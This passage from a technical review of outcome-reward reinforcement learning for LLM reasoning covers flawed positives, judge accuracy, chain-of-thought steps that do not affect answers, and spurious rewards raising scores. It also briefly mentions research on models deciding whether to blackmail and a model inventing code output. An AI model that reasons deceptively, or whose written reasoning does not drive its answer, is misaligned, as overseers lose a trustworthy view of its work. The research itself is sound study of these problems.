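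The shortcut's share of the rollouts keeps growing until the overall success rate passes 30%, the shortcut's own success rate. If training followed the exact average update and nothing else changed, that share would grow from a quarter to more than half before declining.

Sound reasoning eventually becomes dominant in this example, but only because the model already used it in one rollout out of 20. If the model used it in only one out of 1,000, fewer than 1% of groups of eight rollouts would contain a sound one. Accuracy could then stay near 30% for a long time, with almost all the correct answers reached through flawed reasoning.

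### Counting only sound solutions

Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K, a stricter version of pass@k that requires a valid chain of thought as well as a correct answer. In the earlier group of eight rollouts with two correct answers, pass@2 was 46%. If one of those two answers came from flawed reasoning, CoT-Pass@2 is 25%.

Wen and colleagues designed the measure in response to the finding that base models catch up on pass@k. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. A reasoning model with 8 billion parameters judged each chain three times. They report results under three rules, which accept a chain if the judge approved it at least once, at least twice or all three times.

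On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as usual. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every K up to 1,024. AIME 2025 is the more convincing test because its problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The lead was much smaller on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model could solve the problems correctly within a few attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, training did not improve results.

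The AIME results suggest that when the base model solves a problem only at large k, its reasoning is often flawed. However, the judge may not have treated the two models alike. Its instructions count missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, and several of the base model's printed solutions are very brief, so it may have rejected some for brevity rather than bad logic. Yue and colleagues had earlier read chains by hand and found valid base-model solutions to most of the hard AIME problems they checked.

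Judging each chain three times doesn't eliminate wrong approvals, because a model that misreads an argument once is likely to misread it again. Wen and colleagues point out that the chance of three wrong approvals is the cube of the chance of one, so an error rate of 20% would fall to 0.8%, but this assumes that the three judgments are independent.

They also trained Qwen2.5-32B themselves with the DAPO recipe. Pass@1 on AIME 2024 reached about 44%, compared with the 50% or more that DAPO's developers reported. The share of correct answers with a sound chain of thought rose from the first training steps onward, although on hard questions it rose more slowly than accuracy. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its correct answers to them still had flawed reasoning.

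### A flawed share that stays near 30%

Ding and colleagues got a less encouraging result. Before training the models further, they tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on DAPO-Math, the collection of problems used in the DAPO recipe. Only Qwen2.5-Math-7B was a base model. Qwen3-32B, acting as judge, found flaws in 20% to 40% of the three models' rollouts that reached the correct answer.

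The researchers then sorted questions by how often a model answered them correctly. Flawed positives were most common on questions it rarely got right. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with outcome-only reward, accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share stayed at about 30%. That share should have fallen if training had simply turned hard questions into easy ones for the model.

Sound reasoning can become more common even if the share of correct answers with flawed steps stays constant. Suppose that share stays at 30% while accuracy rises from 40% to 70%. Fully sound answers then rise from 28% to 49% of all rollouts, and correct answers with flawed steps rise from 12% to 21%. Training has strengthened both and reduced wrong answers, which is consistent with Wen and colleagues' theorem that sound chains become more common.

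The same numbers are harder to reconcile with their expectation that b, the success rate of unsound chains, falls during training. If sound chains in this example always succeed 90% of the time, b must rise from about 17% to 46%. The model still reasons unsoundly in nearly half its rollouts, but those rollouts reach the right answer much more often, as they would if training had strengthened a shortcut.

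The two experiments also showed different trends, since Wen and colleagues found that the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose. They trained a general model with 32 billion parameters, while Ding and colleagues trained a smaller one specialized in mathematics, and the two groups used different judges. Any of these differences could explain why the trends differed.

### Reducing the reward for flawed solutions

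If a judge can identify flawed positives, training can stop rewarding them. In a preliminary trial, Ding and colleagues treated them as wrong answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose more slowly at first than with ordinary outcome-only reward, but ended up higher. On questions that a model can barely solve, flawed positives may be the only successes it can learn from.

Their final method, flawed-aware policy optimization (FAPO), is milder. A fully sound solution gets +1, a wrong answer −1 and a flawed positive 0. Because GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean, the effect of the 0 reward changes as the model improves. The table shows the advantages in two groups of eight rollouts.

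| Group | Sound | Flawed positive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 4 sound, 2 flawed, 2 wrong | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

Training reinforces flawed positives as long as wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, then begins to suppress them.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B with and without this penalty. The flawed shares in the table are percentages of correct answers, as judged by Qwen3-32B.

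| Test | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed, no penalty | Flawed, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

The penalty raised accuracy on all three tests, and from 28.6% to 33.6% on a programming benchmark. Flawed positives remained very common on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions with four possible answers each. A random guess is right a quarter of the time on such a test, so unsound reasoning often reaches the right answer.

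The fall in the flawed share is less certain than the gain in accuracy. The penalty was applied by a smaller model trained on Qwen3-32B's labels, and Qwen3-32B also measured the result, so part of the improvement may come from learning to pass Qwen3-32B's checks. The researchers therefore had people review 20 correct answers per test from each of the models trained with and without the penalty. The reviewers found flaws in 15 of 60 answers without the penalty and 9 of 60 with it, which is consistent with a fall, but the sample is too small to confirm one.

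Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 39.6 when training switched earlier from reinforcing flawed positives to suppressing them, compared with 36.8 for the default and 32.1 without a penalty. But the penalty sizes listed for these runs don't match the paper's formula, so it is unclear how strong the best penalty was.

Lu and colleagues tested how flawed positives affect accuracy by fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 solutions to questions about images. When 30% of the solutions were flawed instead of none, accuracy fell from 78.6% to 77.0% on the MathVista benchmark and from 63.1% to 61.3% on We-Math. It did not fall on a test of fine visual detail. The model imitated fixed examples and didn't generate its own, so flaws could not become more common from one round to the next.

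Penalizing every invalid step also penalizes rollouts that make a mistake, notice it and correct it, because they count as flawed positives. Ding and colleagues consider such rollouts useful early in training but less desirable once the model can solve a problem directly. With their penalty, responses became shorter late in training. This saves tokens, but the penalty may also discourage some of the checking and backtracking that helped models on tasks such as Countdown.

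More detailed step rewards can fail in worse ways. Ding and colleagues also tried a reward based on the proportion of correct steps before the first error. The model learned to write only the steps it was very confident about, so its solutions jumped from one point to another. It stopped improving after some early gains.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, found a similar tension when they trained the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Their process reward compared each calculation with those in a reference solution. Training with this reward alone raised accuracy to 63.7%, compared with 53.8% for outcome-only reward. But in a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the model's chains were logically well formed, compared with 40% after outcome-only training and 56% before any training. The abstract reports higher step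 validity for the process reward, but the paper's table contradicts this. The sample is small, but the result shows how a model could match more reference calculations without producing a coherent argument. With a mixture of 90% process reward and 10% outcome reward, 60% of chains were well formed.

### Questions that earn reward but never improve

Flawed positives may also help explain why models fail to improve on some questions during training. A question can't contribute to training if the model never answers it correctly, but Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found many questions that the model occasionally answered correctly but didn't get better at.

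They called a question hard if the untrained model succeeded less than 10% of the time. They called a hard question unlearnable if the model produced at least one correct rollout during training but still succeeded in fewer than 10% of 32 attempts at the end. Because this cutoff is arbitrary, they trained each model three times and counted a question as learnable or unlearnable only if it got the same label in all three runs.

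| Kind of question | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable | 25.6% | 14.2% | 31.6% |
| Unlearnable | 30.2% | 16.7% | 21.9% |
| No correct rollout in at least one run | 23.5% | 47.2% | 37.7% |

The percentages refer to hard questions only, and those that changed category between runs make up the remainder.

To test whether correct rollouts on the unlearnable questions were too rare, the researchers gave every question exactly one correct rollout in each group of eight, reusing earlier ones when necessary. Learnable questions then improved more slowly, but the unlearnable ones still didn't catch up. Using groups of 64 rollouts or fine-tuning on correct solutions didn't close the gap. Loosening the clipping rule and removing the penalty for drifting from the reference copy also failed to close it.

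They then compared the gradients of correct rollouts, meaning the directions in which training on those rollouts moves the model's parameters. Easy questions had very similar gradients, so learning from one should help with the others. The gradients of unlearnable questions had little in common with those of other questions or even with one another. Training on the rest of the data therefore strengthened few habits that carried over to the unlearnable questions.

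The reasoning behind correct answers was also worse on unlearnable questions from the start of training, according to GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model that rated it from 0 to 5. The gap then widened because reasoning improved substantially only on learnable questions.

In one example, the model had to find the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and no coordinate is negative. It described the region as a flat square, two of whose corners had negative coordinates. It then gave the square an area of 256, multiplied this by 1/8 without justification, and got 32. The correct volume is also 32, because the region is a prism with a base of area 8 and a height of 4.

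Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has flawed internal representations of these questions, which reinforcement learning can't easily repair. A simpler possibility is that much of the reward came from luck. If the model reaches 32 by a different faulty route each time, its correct rollouts share no step that raises the chance of success, so averaging over them can strengthen little except the answer. Chen and colleagues mention that after prolonged training, rewards on some unlearnable questions suddenly rose while performance on other problems fell. Memorized answers could produce this pattern, but the pattern alone doesn't prove memorization.

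Training on related problems helped surprisingly little. The researchers had GPT-5 write similar problems for each unlearnable question, as well as subproblems that together would give its answer. The model learned the subproblems even faster than the original learnable questions but made only slight progress on the unlearnable ones, probably by overfitting. This casts doubt on the idea that models need only easier problems to build up a skill. More training before reinforcement learning may work better. Two versions of Llama-3.2-3B that other researchers trained on 20 billion additional tokens had more similar gradients on hard questions, although this doesn't guarantee that they would learn those questions.

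These experiments used models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. A question that one of them cannot learn to answer may be easy for a larger model.

### How far to trust the judges

Nearly all these findings depend on a language model's judgment of which steps are valid. Ding and colleagues tested several such judges on solutions that all reached the right answer, some sound and others with known errors. They measured precision, the share of flagged solutions that were flawed, and recall, the share of flawed solutions that the judge flagged.

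| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.0% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 69.4% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 74.3% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.1% | 90.8% |
| FAPO-GenRM-4B | 87.5% | 91.4% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught almost every flawed solution, but about three in ten of the solutions it flagged were sound. Judges like this often objected to trivial matters, such as an unsimplified fraction. Ding and colleagues created FAPO-GenRM-4B by training the same model to locate the first error, with a larger penalty the farther its guess was from the true position. FAPO-GenRM-4B slightly outperformed Qwen3-32B, whose labels it had learned from. Using it instead of Qwen3-4B-Instruct to decide which solutions to penalize also produced a better reasoning model.

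The choice of judge can change the measured rate considerably. If 28% of a model's correct answers truly had flawed steps and the judges performed as they did in this test, Qwen3-32B would flag about 30% of the correct answers, Qwen3-4B-Instruct nearly 40%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct about 21%. Precision falls as flaws become rarer, so a very low figure, such as the 1.7% for FAPO on AIME 2025, could consist largely of false alarms.

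This makes Ding and colleagues' 30% reasonably credible as a rough level, since it comes from one of the better judges, Qwen3-32B. In the model trained without a penalty, their human reviewers also found flaws in 4 of 20 answers (20%) on AIME 2024 and 10 of 20 (50%) on GPQA-Diamond, close to the judge's rates of 15.5% and 45.7%. This evidence is weaker support for comparing rates across studies, or across models that write in different styles. A judge also labels a step as valid or invalid without testing whether the final answer depended on it.

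Models may judge reasoning better when they can compare it with a worked solution. Lu and colleagues collected about 30,000 flawed positives (right answers reached through flawed steps) on image questions, checked 1,000 of them by hand and confirmed real errors in 95.8% of that sample. They then asked two models to judge the flawed positives with different amounts of help.

| Judge | No reference | Final answer | Full solution |
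|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46.3% caught | 50.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 51.3% caught | 54.6% | 82.1% |

Giving the judge the correct answer barely helped, which makes sense because these solutions all reached it. Giving it the full solution made a large difference, while using a judge seven times the size made almost no difference.

But Lu and colleagues chose the cases in a way that exaggerates this advantage. They started from responses that Qwen3-VL-32B had rejected when given the full solution, and kept those that the larger model also rejected. Flaws that are hard to spot even with a solution were therefore less likely to enter the test. With the same method, they identified 20,600 flawed positives among roughly 230,000 rollouts from one pass of training on an 8-billion-parameter model. That is 8.9% of all rollouts and about 15% of those with a correct answer, and the true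 rate may be higher.

The test also contained only flawed solutions, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 100%. For training, it matters just as much how often a judge with a reference solution rejects a sound argument for taking a different route.

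## Steps on which the answer does not depend

Even a valid step may play no part in producing the answer. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) changed some numbers in a model's chain of thought, left a later self-check unchanged, and had the model answer from the altered text. The self-check was correct, and following it would have led back to the right answer, but in one example the model did not follow it and gave a wrong answer.

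An answer can also depend on an invalid step. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) includes a trained model's solution to a problem about the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The model described it as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and multiplied ½ × 6 × 1.5 to get 4.5. This is a flawed positive, and the answer seems to have come from the false triangle.

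When a chain of thought calculates an answer from a set of dimensions, the answer may only seem to depend on them, because the model might have known the answer already and found dimensions to fit. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that even a fully consistent chain may be an explanation after the fact. To find out whether a model uses a step, researchers have to change or remove it and see whether the answer changes.

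### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues use two measures. Causal importance is about the model's own use of its chain. The researchers take a finished rollout, cut the chain after each token and force the model to answer at once. They compare the probability of the original answer after k tokens, p_k, with its probability after all T tokens, p_T:

causal importance = average over all k of JS(p_k, p_T)

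The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) measures how far apart two probabilities are. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 when they are equal and 1 when one probability is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose two models write the same four-step chain for 17 × 24. To keep the example short, the table shows the chain cut after each step instead of after each token.

| Last step before the cut | Model A, probability of 408 | Distance from 0.95 | Model B, probability of 408 | Distance from 0.95 |
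|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split 24 into 20 and 4 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 17 × 20 = 340 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 17 × 4 = 68 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 340 + 68 = 408 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |

The average is 0.38 for model A and less than 0.01 for model B. Model B could nearly always give the answer before writing out the multiplication. A reader who saw only the text couldn't tell the two models apart.

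The score also depends on where in the chain the answer settles. If the answer's probability jumps from 0.05 to 0.95 after the first tenth of the tokens and stays there, causal importance is only about 0.07, even though the model needed that first tenth. A low score can therefore mean that most, but not all, of the chain did not affect the answer.

Sufficiency is about what a reader can get from the chain. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears in the chain and give the rest to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, which follows the reasoning to an answer, once with the question and once without it. The chain scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The test is lenient, since a chain can pass with steps missing. Scores from GPT-4.1-mini had a correlation of 0.97 with the originals, so the choice of second model made little difference.

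A chain can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Model B's chain is easy to follow but has little effect on the model's answer, while another model might depend on cryptic notes that are useless to anyone else.

### Forty tasks

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles and exercises. They started from the instruction-tuned version, which can already write a chain of thought on request, and rewarded only the final answer.

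Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and finished below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy gained more than 50 percentage points. Chains that scored well before training also tended to score well afterward, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency.

Some chains shrank to almost nothing. On futoshiki, a number puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model ended up writing "reasoning process here", a phrase from the prompt template. On a task that involves applying a series of operations to a grid of numbers, Qwen's chains became lists of the operations without the resulting grids, even as accuracy rose.

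Yu and colleagues conclude that the model had settled on its answers before writing such chains. A low score can also come from a chain that helped only early on, so they trained new copies of the model to answer directly, without a chain. The copies trained to reason were on average 5 points less accurate than these new copies on tasks where both measures had finished below 0.15, and 18 points more accurate on the other tasks. The low-scoring chains had evidently contributed little to learning the tasks.

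The expected-push formula explains this, since outcome-only reward doesn't strengthen steps that make no difference to success. The reward can still raise accuracy by strengthening the tokens of the answer, if the network can work out the answer internally. Training then improves the model's answers while its chain of thought drifts.

By contrast, when the researchers trained the model on the hardest level of the MATH problems, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. A model this small can't do much competition mathematics without writing it down, so useful steps raise its success rate and the reward strengthens them. The declines on ReasoningGym are therefore poor evidence about the mathematical training that most other studies examined. But even after training on MATH, most of the model's chains failed the sufficiency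 test.

### Example chains and added rewards

A little supervised training before reinforcement learning made the chains much more useful. For eight tasks on which both measures had finished near zero, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on chains from OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers, and then ran the usual reinforcement learning.

| Example chains | Causal importance at the end | Sufficiency at the end |
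|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18 to 0.28 | about 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Working through these tasks therefore helped, but outcome-only reward hadn't led the model to do so. The starting model probably wrote useful chains too rarely for training to amplify them, as with Llama's backtracking in the Countdown experiment.

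The other remedy, which needs no examples, adds a rollout's causal importance or its sufficiency to the reward for a correct answer. Rewarding one measure generally also raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could have raised its sufficiency score by copying the question into the chain, so the researchers also scored the chains with any restatement of the question removed, and the gains remained.

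Neither added reward checks whether a step is valid. In one printed example, a model that earned extra reward for causal importance was asked to count the 1s in the binary form of 102,202,527. It wrote a binary number with eight 1s and then reported sixteen, when the correct count is seventeen. The added rewards also did not reliably help on tasks the starting model could hardly ever solve. The sufficiency reward requires a grader that reads the chain of thought, which OpenAI's training guidelines advise against.

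### Longer answers without more reasoning

On ReasoningGym, the chains of thought that the answer did not depend on were mostly short. In mathematics, training often makes responses longer, partly because the original GRPO divides each rollout's update by its length, which favors long wrong answers over short ones.

If a wrong answer's advantage of −1 is divided by the length of the response, each token gets −0.001 in a response of 1,000 tokens but only −0.00025 in one of 4,000. If a model has gone wrong after 1,000 tokens, is equally likely to stop there or ramble on to 4,000, and will give a wrong answer either way, then stopping gets −0.001 and continuing gets −0.00025. The expected push toward continuing is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.00025 + 0.001), or about +0.0002, so training makes the model ramble more. Without the division the push would be zero, because continuing doesn't change the chance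 of success.

The effect is reversed for correct answers, where a short one gets more credit per token than a long one. The model therefore learns to write shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that training only on correct rollouts would favor shorter outputs, while training only on wrong ones would favor longer ones. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), the wrong answers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base under GRPO were longer than its correct ones. Hard questions probably contribute to that gap too, since they lead to both long attempts and mistakes.

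Liu and colleagues call their corrected version Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It divides every rollout by the same constant, such as the maximum response length, and drops the division by the standard deviation. They compared the two algorithms on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Responses grew longer under both as the reward rose, but once the reward began to level off, they kept growing only under the original algorithm. Wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter under Dr. GRPO and accuracy was about the same, so the extra tokens had evidently done little for accuracy.

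Liu and colleagues also found GRPO's division by response length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every text block has the same length. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which also gives every token equal weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, presents both Dr. GRPO and DAPO as established fixes.

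A model doesn't gain an incentive to use its chain of thought when training stops encouraging needless length. Yu and colleagues repeated five of their tasks with Dr. GRPO, which removes that encouragement, and found the chains as uninformative as before. On a small sudoku, training with Dr. GRPO and with the original algorithm produced the same sentence, which said the model would deduce the missing numbers, but no deduction followed.

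### Idle steps in larger models

Larger models also write steps on which the answer does not depend, especially on easy questions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS (120 billion). The study made the models answer before finishing their reasoning and also trained probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from a model's internal activity. On MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly requires recall, both methods could often identify the final answer near the start of the chain, well before another language model could tell from the text. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 went through the four options three times, although the probe was more than 90% confident in its prediction from the beginning. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the answer became predictable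 gradually, at about the same pace as it emerged in the text.

Backtracking and similar turns were about twice as frequent per step in the MMLU responses where the probe was less confident. This suggests that these turns usually reflect real uncertainty, although the researchers found no consistent link between individual turns and changes in the probe's prediction. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call an external tool. When they altered the model's internal activity to reverse the decision, the chain often justified the new choice.

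Even when a model's answer depends on its chain, it may not depend on every step. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 14 to 26 billion parameters and kept only rollouts in which the chain made the model much more confident. They forced the model to answer after every sentence of the chain. Confidence typically jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. Gemma-4-26B often reached this point within the first 13% to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

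To check the result, they corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME 2025 problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the jump and removed the text after it, the model kept its answer in 61% of cases. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the jump and left the earlier text intact, it kept its answer in 95%. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. The later text clearly matters less, but the answer still depends on it in part, since altering half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of cases.

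Their definition of the jump also has a problem, because it depends on the model's final answer. If a late check had found a mistake and changed the answer, the jump would have come after the check. The text that follows a jump therefore consists of checks that happened to find nothing. Such a check can still be worth making, since it could have found a mistake. This may be why accuracy fell when Kang and colleagues cut off reflection that mostly confirmed the first answer.

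Estimates of how many steps don't affect the answer vary widely with the method. Zhao and colleagues altered the numbers in one step at a time and measured the effect on the model's confidence in its answer, once with the earlier steps intact and once with them altered too. They call a step decorative if the average of the two effects is 0.005 or less. By this standard, nearly 60% of steps on the MATH problems were decorative in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the half of the steps with the lowest averages left accuracy largely unchanged.

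Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, reach a much more favorable conclusion about reinforcement learning. They deleted one sentence at a time from the written reasoning of 16 models. On grade-school mathematics, a deletion changed the answer 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and more than 90% of the time for two DeepSeek-R1 models, but only 9% for GPT-5.4 and 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the difference to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

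That explanation is doubtful. The two DeepSeek models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, are distilled versions trained to imitate R1's output, with no reinforcement learning of their own. Basu and Chakraborty classified Grok-4's reasoning mode as not trained this way, partly because it behaved differently, so the classification assumes what they set out to show. They also tested commercial models through their public interfaces, where the visible steps may not be the ones that produced the answer.

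Deleting single steps also misses redundancy. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of the mathematics problems with a chain of thought and 2% without one, yet deleting any one sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time. If a chain reaches 408 by two routes, the model can still answer correctly after either is deleted, so each step seems unnecessary even though the model needs the chain.

### Whether cutting a chain is a fair test

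A model normally answers after it has finished reasoning. Forcing it to answer halfway through puts it in a situation that was rare in training, so its response may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence that unnatural edits to a chain of thought can make it look as if a step has no effect when it does. The researchers inserted sentences into the chains of models deciding whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other chains changed the decisions little. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behavior. Models also tended to restate an idea after the researchers removed it, which hides the idea's influence.

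This evidence concerns insertions, though, and a cut leaves only text that the model wrote itself. *LIFT* (2025) recommends cutting partly for this reason. After a cut, only the demand for an answer is unnatural. If that demand confuses the model, its early answers will be worse than they should be, and the chain will look more important than it is. This error therefore can't explain the very low scores that Yu and colleagues found.

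Forced answers show whether a model could have answered without the rest of the chain, but the model may still rely on the chain when it is there. Corrupting the numbers tests reliance more directly, but it again gives the model unnatural text. Yu and colleagues' comparison with models trained to answer directly avoids both problems, because each model answers in the way it was trained to.

Forced answers also measure the wrong quantity for questions about credit. Outcome-only reward strengthens steps that raise the model's chance of success when it continues freely. In the example above, splitting 24 into 20 and 4 could raise that chance considerably. A forced answer right after the split would miss this, because model A's chance of answering 408 at that point is only 5%. Macar and colleagues' method can estimate the effect by sampling many free continuations from a chosen point. They applied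 it to finished models, while Yu and colleagues, who followed models through training, used forced answers.

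## Random and wrong rewards that raise scores

An outcome-only reward can raise accuracy even when the chain of thought does not contribute to the answer, but the reward normally depends on whether the answer is right. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba had specialized for mathematics, with rewards that did not depend on the correct answer or were given for wrong answers. The model's test scores rose almost as much as with correct rewards.

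Every run used GRPO with the same questions and settings, and each rollout received a reward of 1 or 0. The model's pass@1 on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training, and the table shows how much it had risen after 300 steps.

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
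| Wrong label | The same, but only on questions where that answer was wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | +13.8 |

The wrong-label and random rewards are spurious, meaning unrelated or opposed to correctness. On AIME 2024, each raised the score by about 10 points, compared with 15 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the model's training data ended, the four substitutes for the correct reward changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The test has only 30 problems, so a difference of two points may be noise.

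Shao and colleagues repeated the training on other models. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also improved, but with random rewards it took more than 100 steps to do so. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. Three models already trained with reinforcement learning barely improved with almost all of the rewards.

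The gain from wrong labels is easier to explain than the gain from random rewards. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so they reward reasoning that is mostly sound. A model also has to state a readable answer to match any label. Some of the labels may also have been correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that used a model's answers marked wrong as labels. It found that 16.4% of them were correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the checker missed an equivalent answer.

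### Solutions written as code

Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it had no way to run the code. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, made up the program's output (10.816653826391969, which is accurate) and gave the correct answer, 3√13.

Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, more often than those without. For responses without code, the paper gives accuracies of 28%, 29% and 35% in different places, but only 28% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.

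Under most of the rewards, the share of responses with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps. With random rewards, it rose more slowly and reached 95.6%. Correct rewards also raised the share at first, but it later fell as the model got better at solving problems in prose. Evidently, a reward that tracks correctness could improve the model's prose solutions, while the other rewards mostly made code more common.

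More frequent use of code can't account for the whole gain alone. If the success rates with and without code had stayed the same, the rise in code use from 65% to 95.6% would have lifted the score to 59.5%, a gain of 10 points compared with the actual 21.4. Shao and colleagues sorted the questions by whether the model used prose or code to answer them before and after training. Averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the gain came from questions on which the model switched from prose to code, but other changes may have helped on those questions too.

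To test whether code caused any of the improvement, the researchers made models begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Usual score | Score with the Python opening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |

Code helps the two mathematical models and harms the other two, so whether more code raises a score depends on what the model learned earlier. This fits the pattern of amplification, except that a random reward contains no information about whether code is useful.

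Habits other than writing code also play a part. When the researchers withheld the reward from any response containing "python", the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong-label reward worked as well as before on MATH-500, though less well on harder tests. The paper reports no version of the random reward that excludes code, so the evidence that code drove the gain from that reward is indirect. The model also tended to repeat itself, and a reward for avoiding repetition raised its scores without checking answers. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, and that Llama and Qwen reasoned differently on them.

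### Why a coin toss should teach nothing

Implicit credit assignment favors a choice when rollouts that contain it receive more reward than average. If a coin toss sets the reward, rollouts receive a reward of 1 half the time, with or without code. Every choice then has an expected advantage of zero, so on average the reward doesn't push the model toward or away from any choice.

If most answers are right, then most of the answers that random rewards reinforce are right, but so are most of the ones they penalize, and the two effects cancel. Mostly rewarding right answers therefore doesn't explain why random rewards help.

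Even when the expected push is zero, each batch moves the model in some direction, and a single run can drift a long way by chance. A gain that recurs across runs must have another source, such as a bias in the update rule, a starting model that most changes would improve, or a test that scored the starting model too low.

The researchers also varied the probability that the coin gave a reward. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001 all produced gains of 15 to 20 points, at different speeds. At 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain a reward, or roughly one question in each batch of 64. A probability of zero changed nothing, as expected.

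### How clipping could favor common tokens

Shao and colleagues examined clipping as a possible source of the bias. Their program sampled 1,024 rollouts from a frozen copy of the model, then updated the live model eight times, using 128 rollouts each time. For every token, it divided the live model's probability by the frozen copy's. Clipping, with a limit of 0.2, ignored any update that would raise this ratio once it had passed 1.2 or lower it once it had fallen below 0.8.

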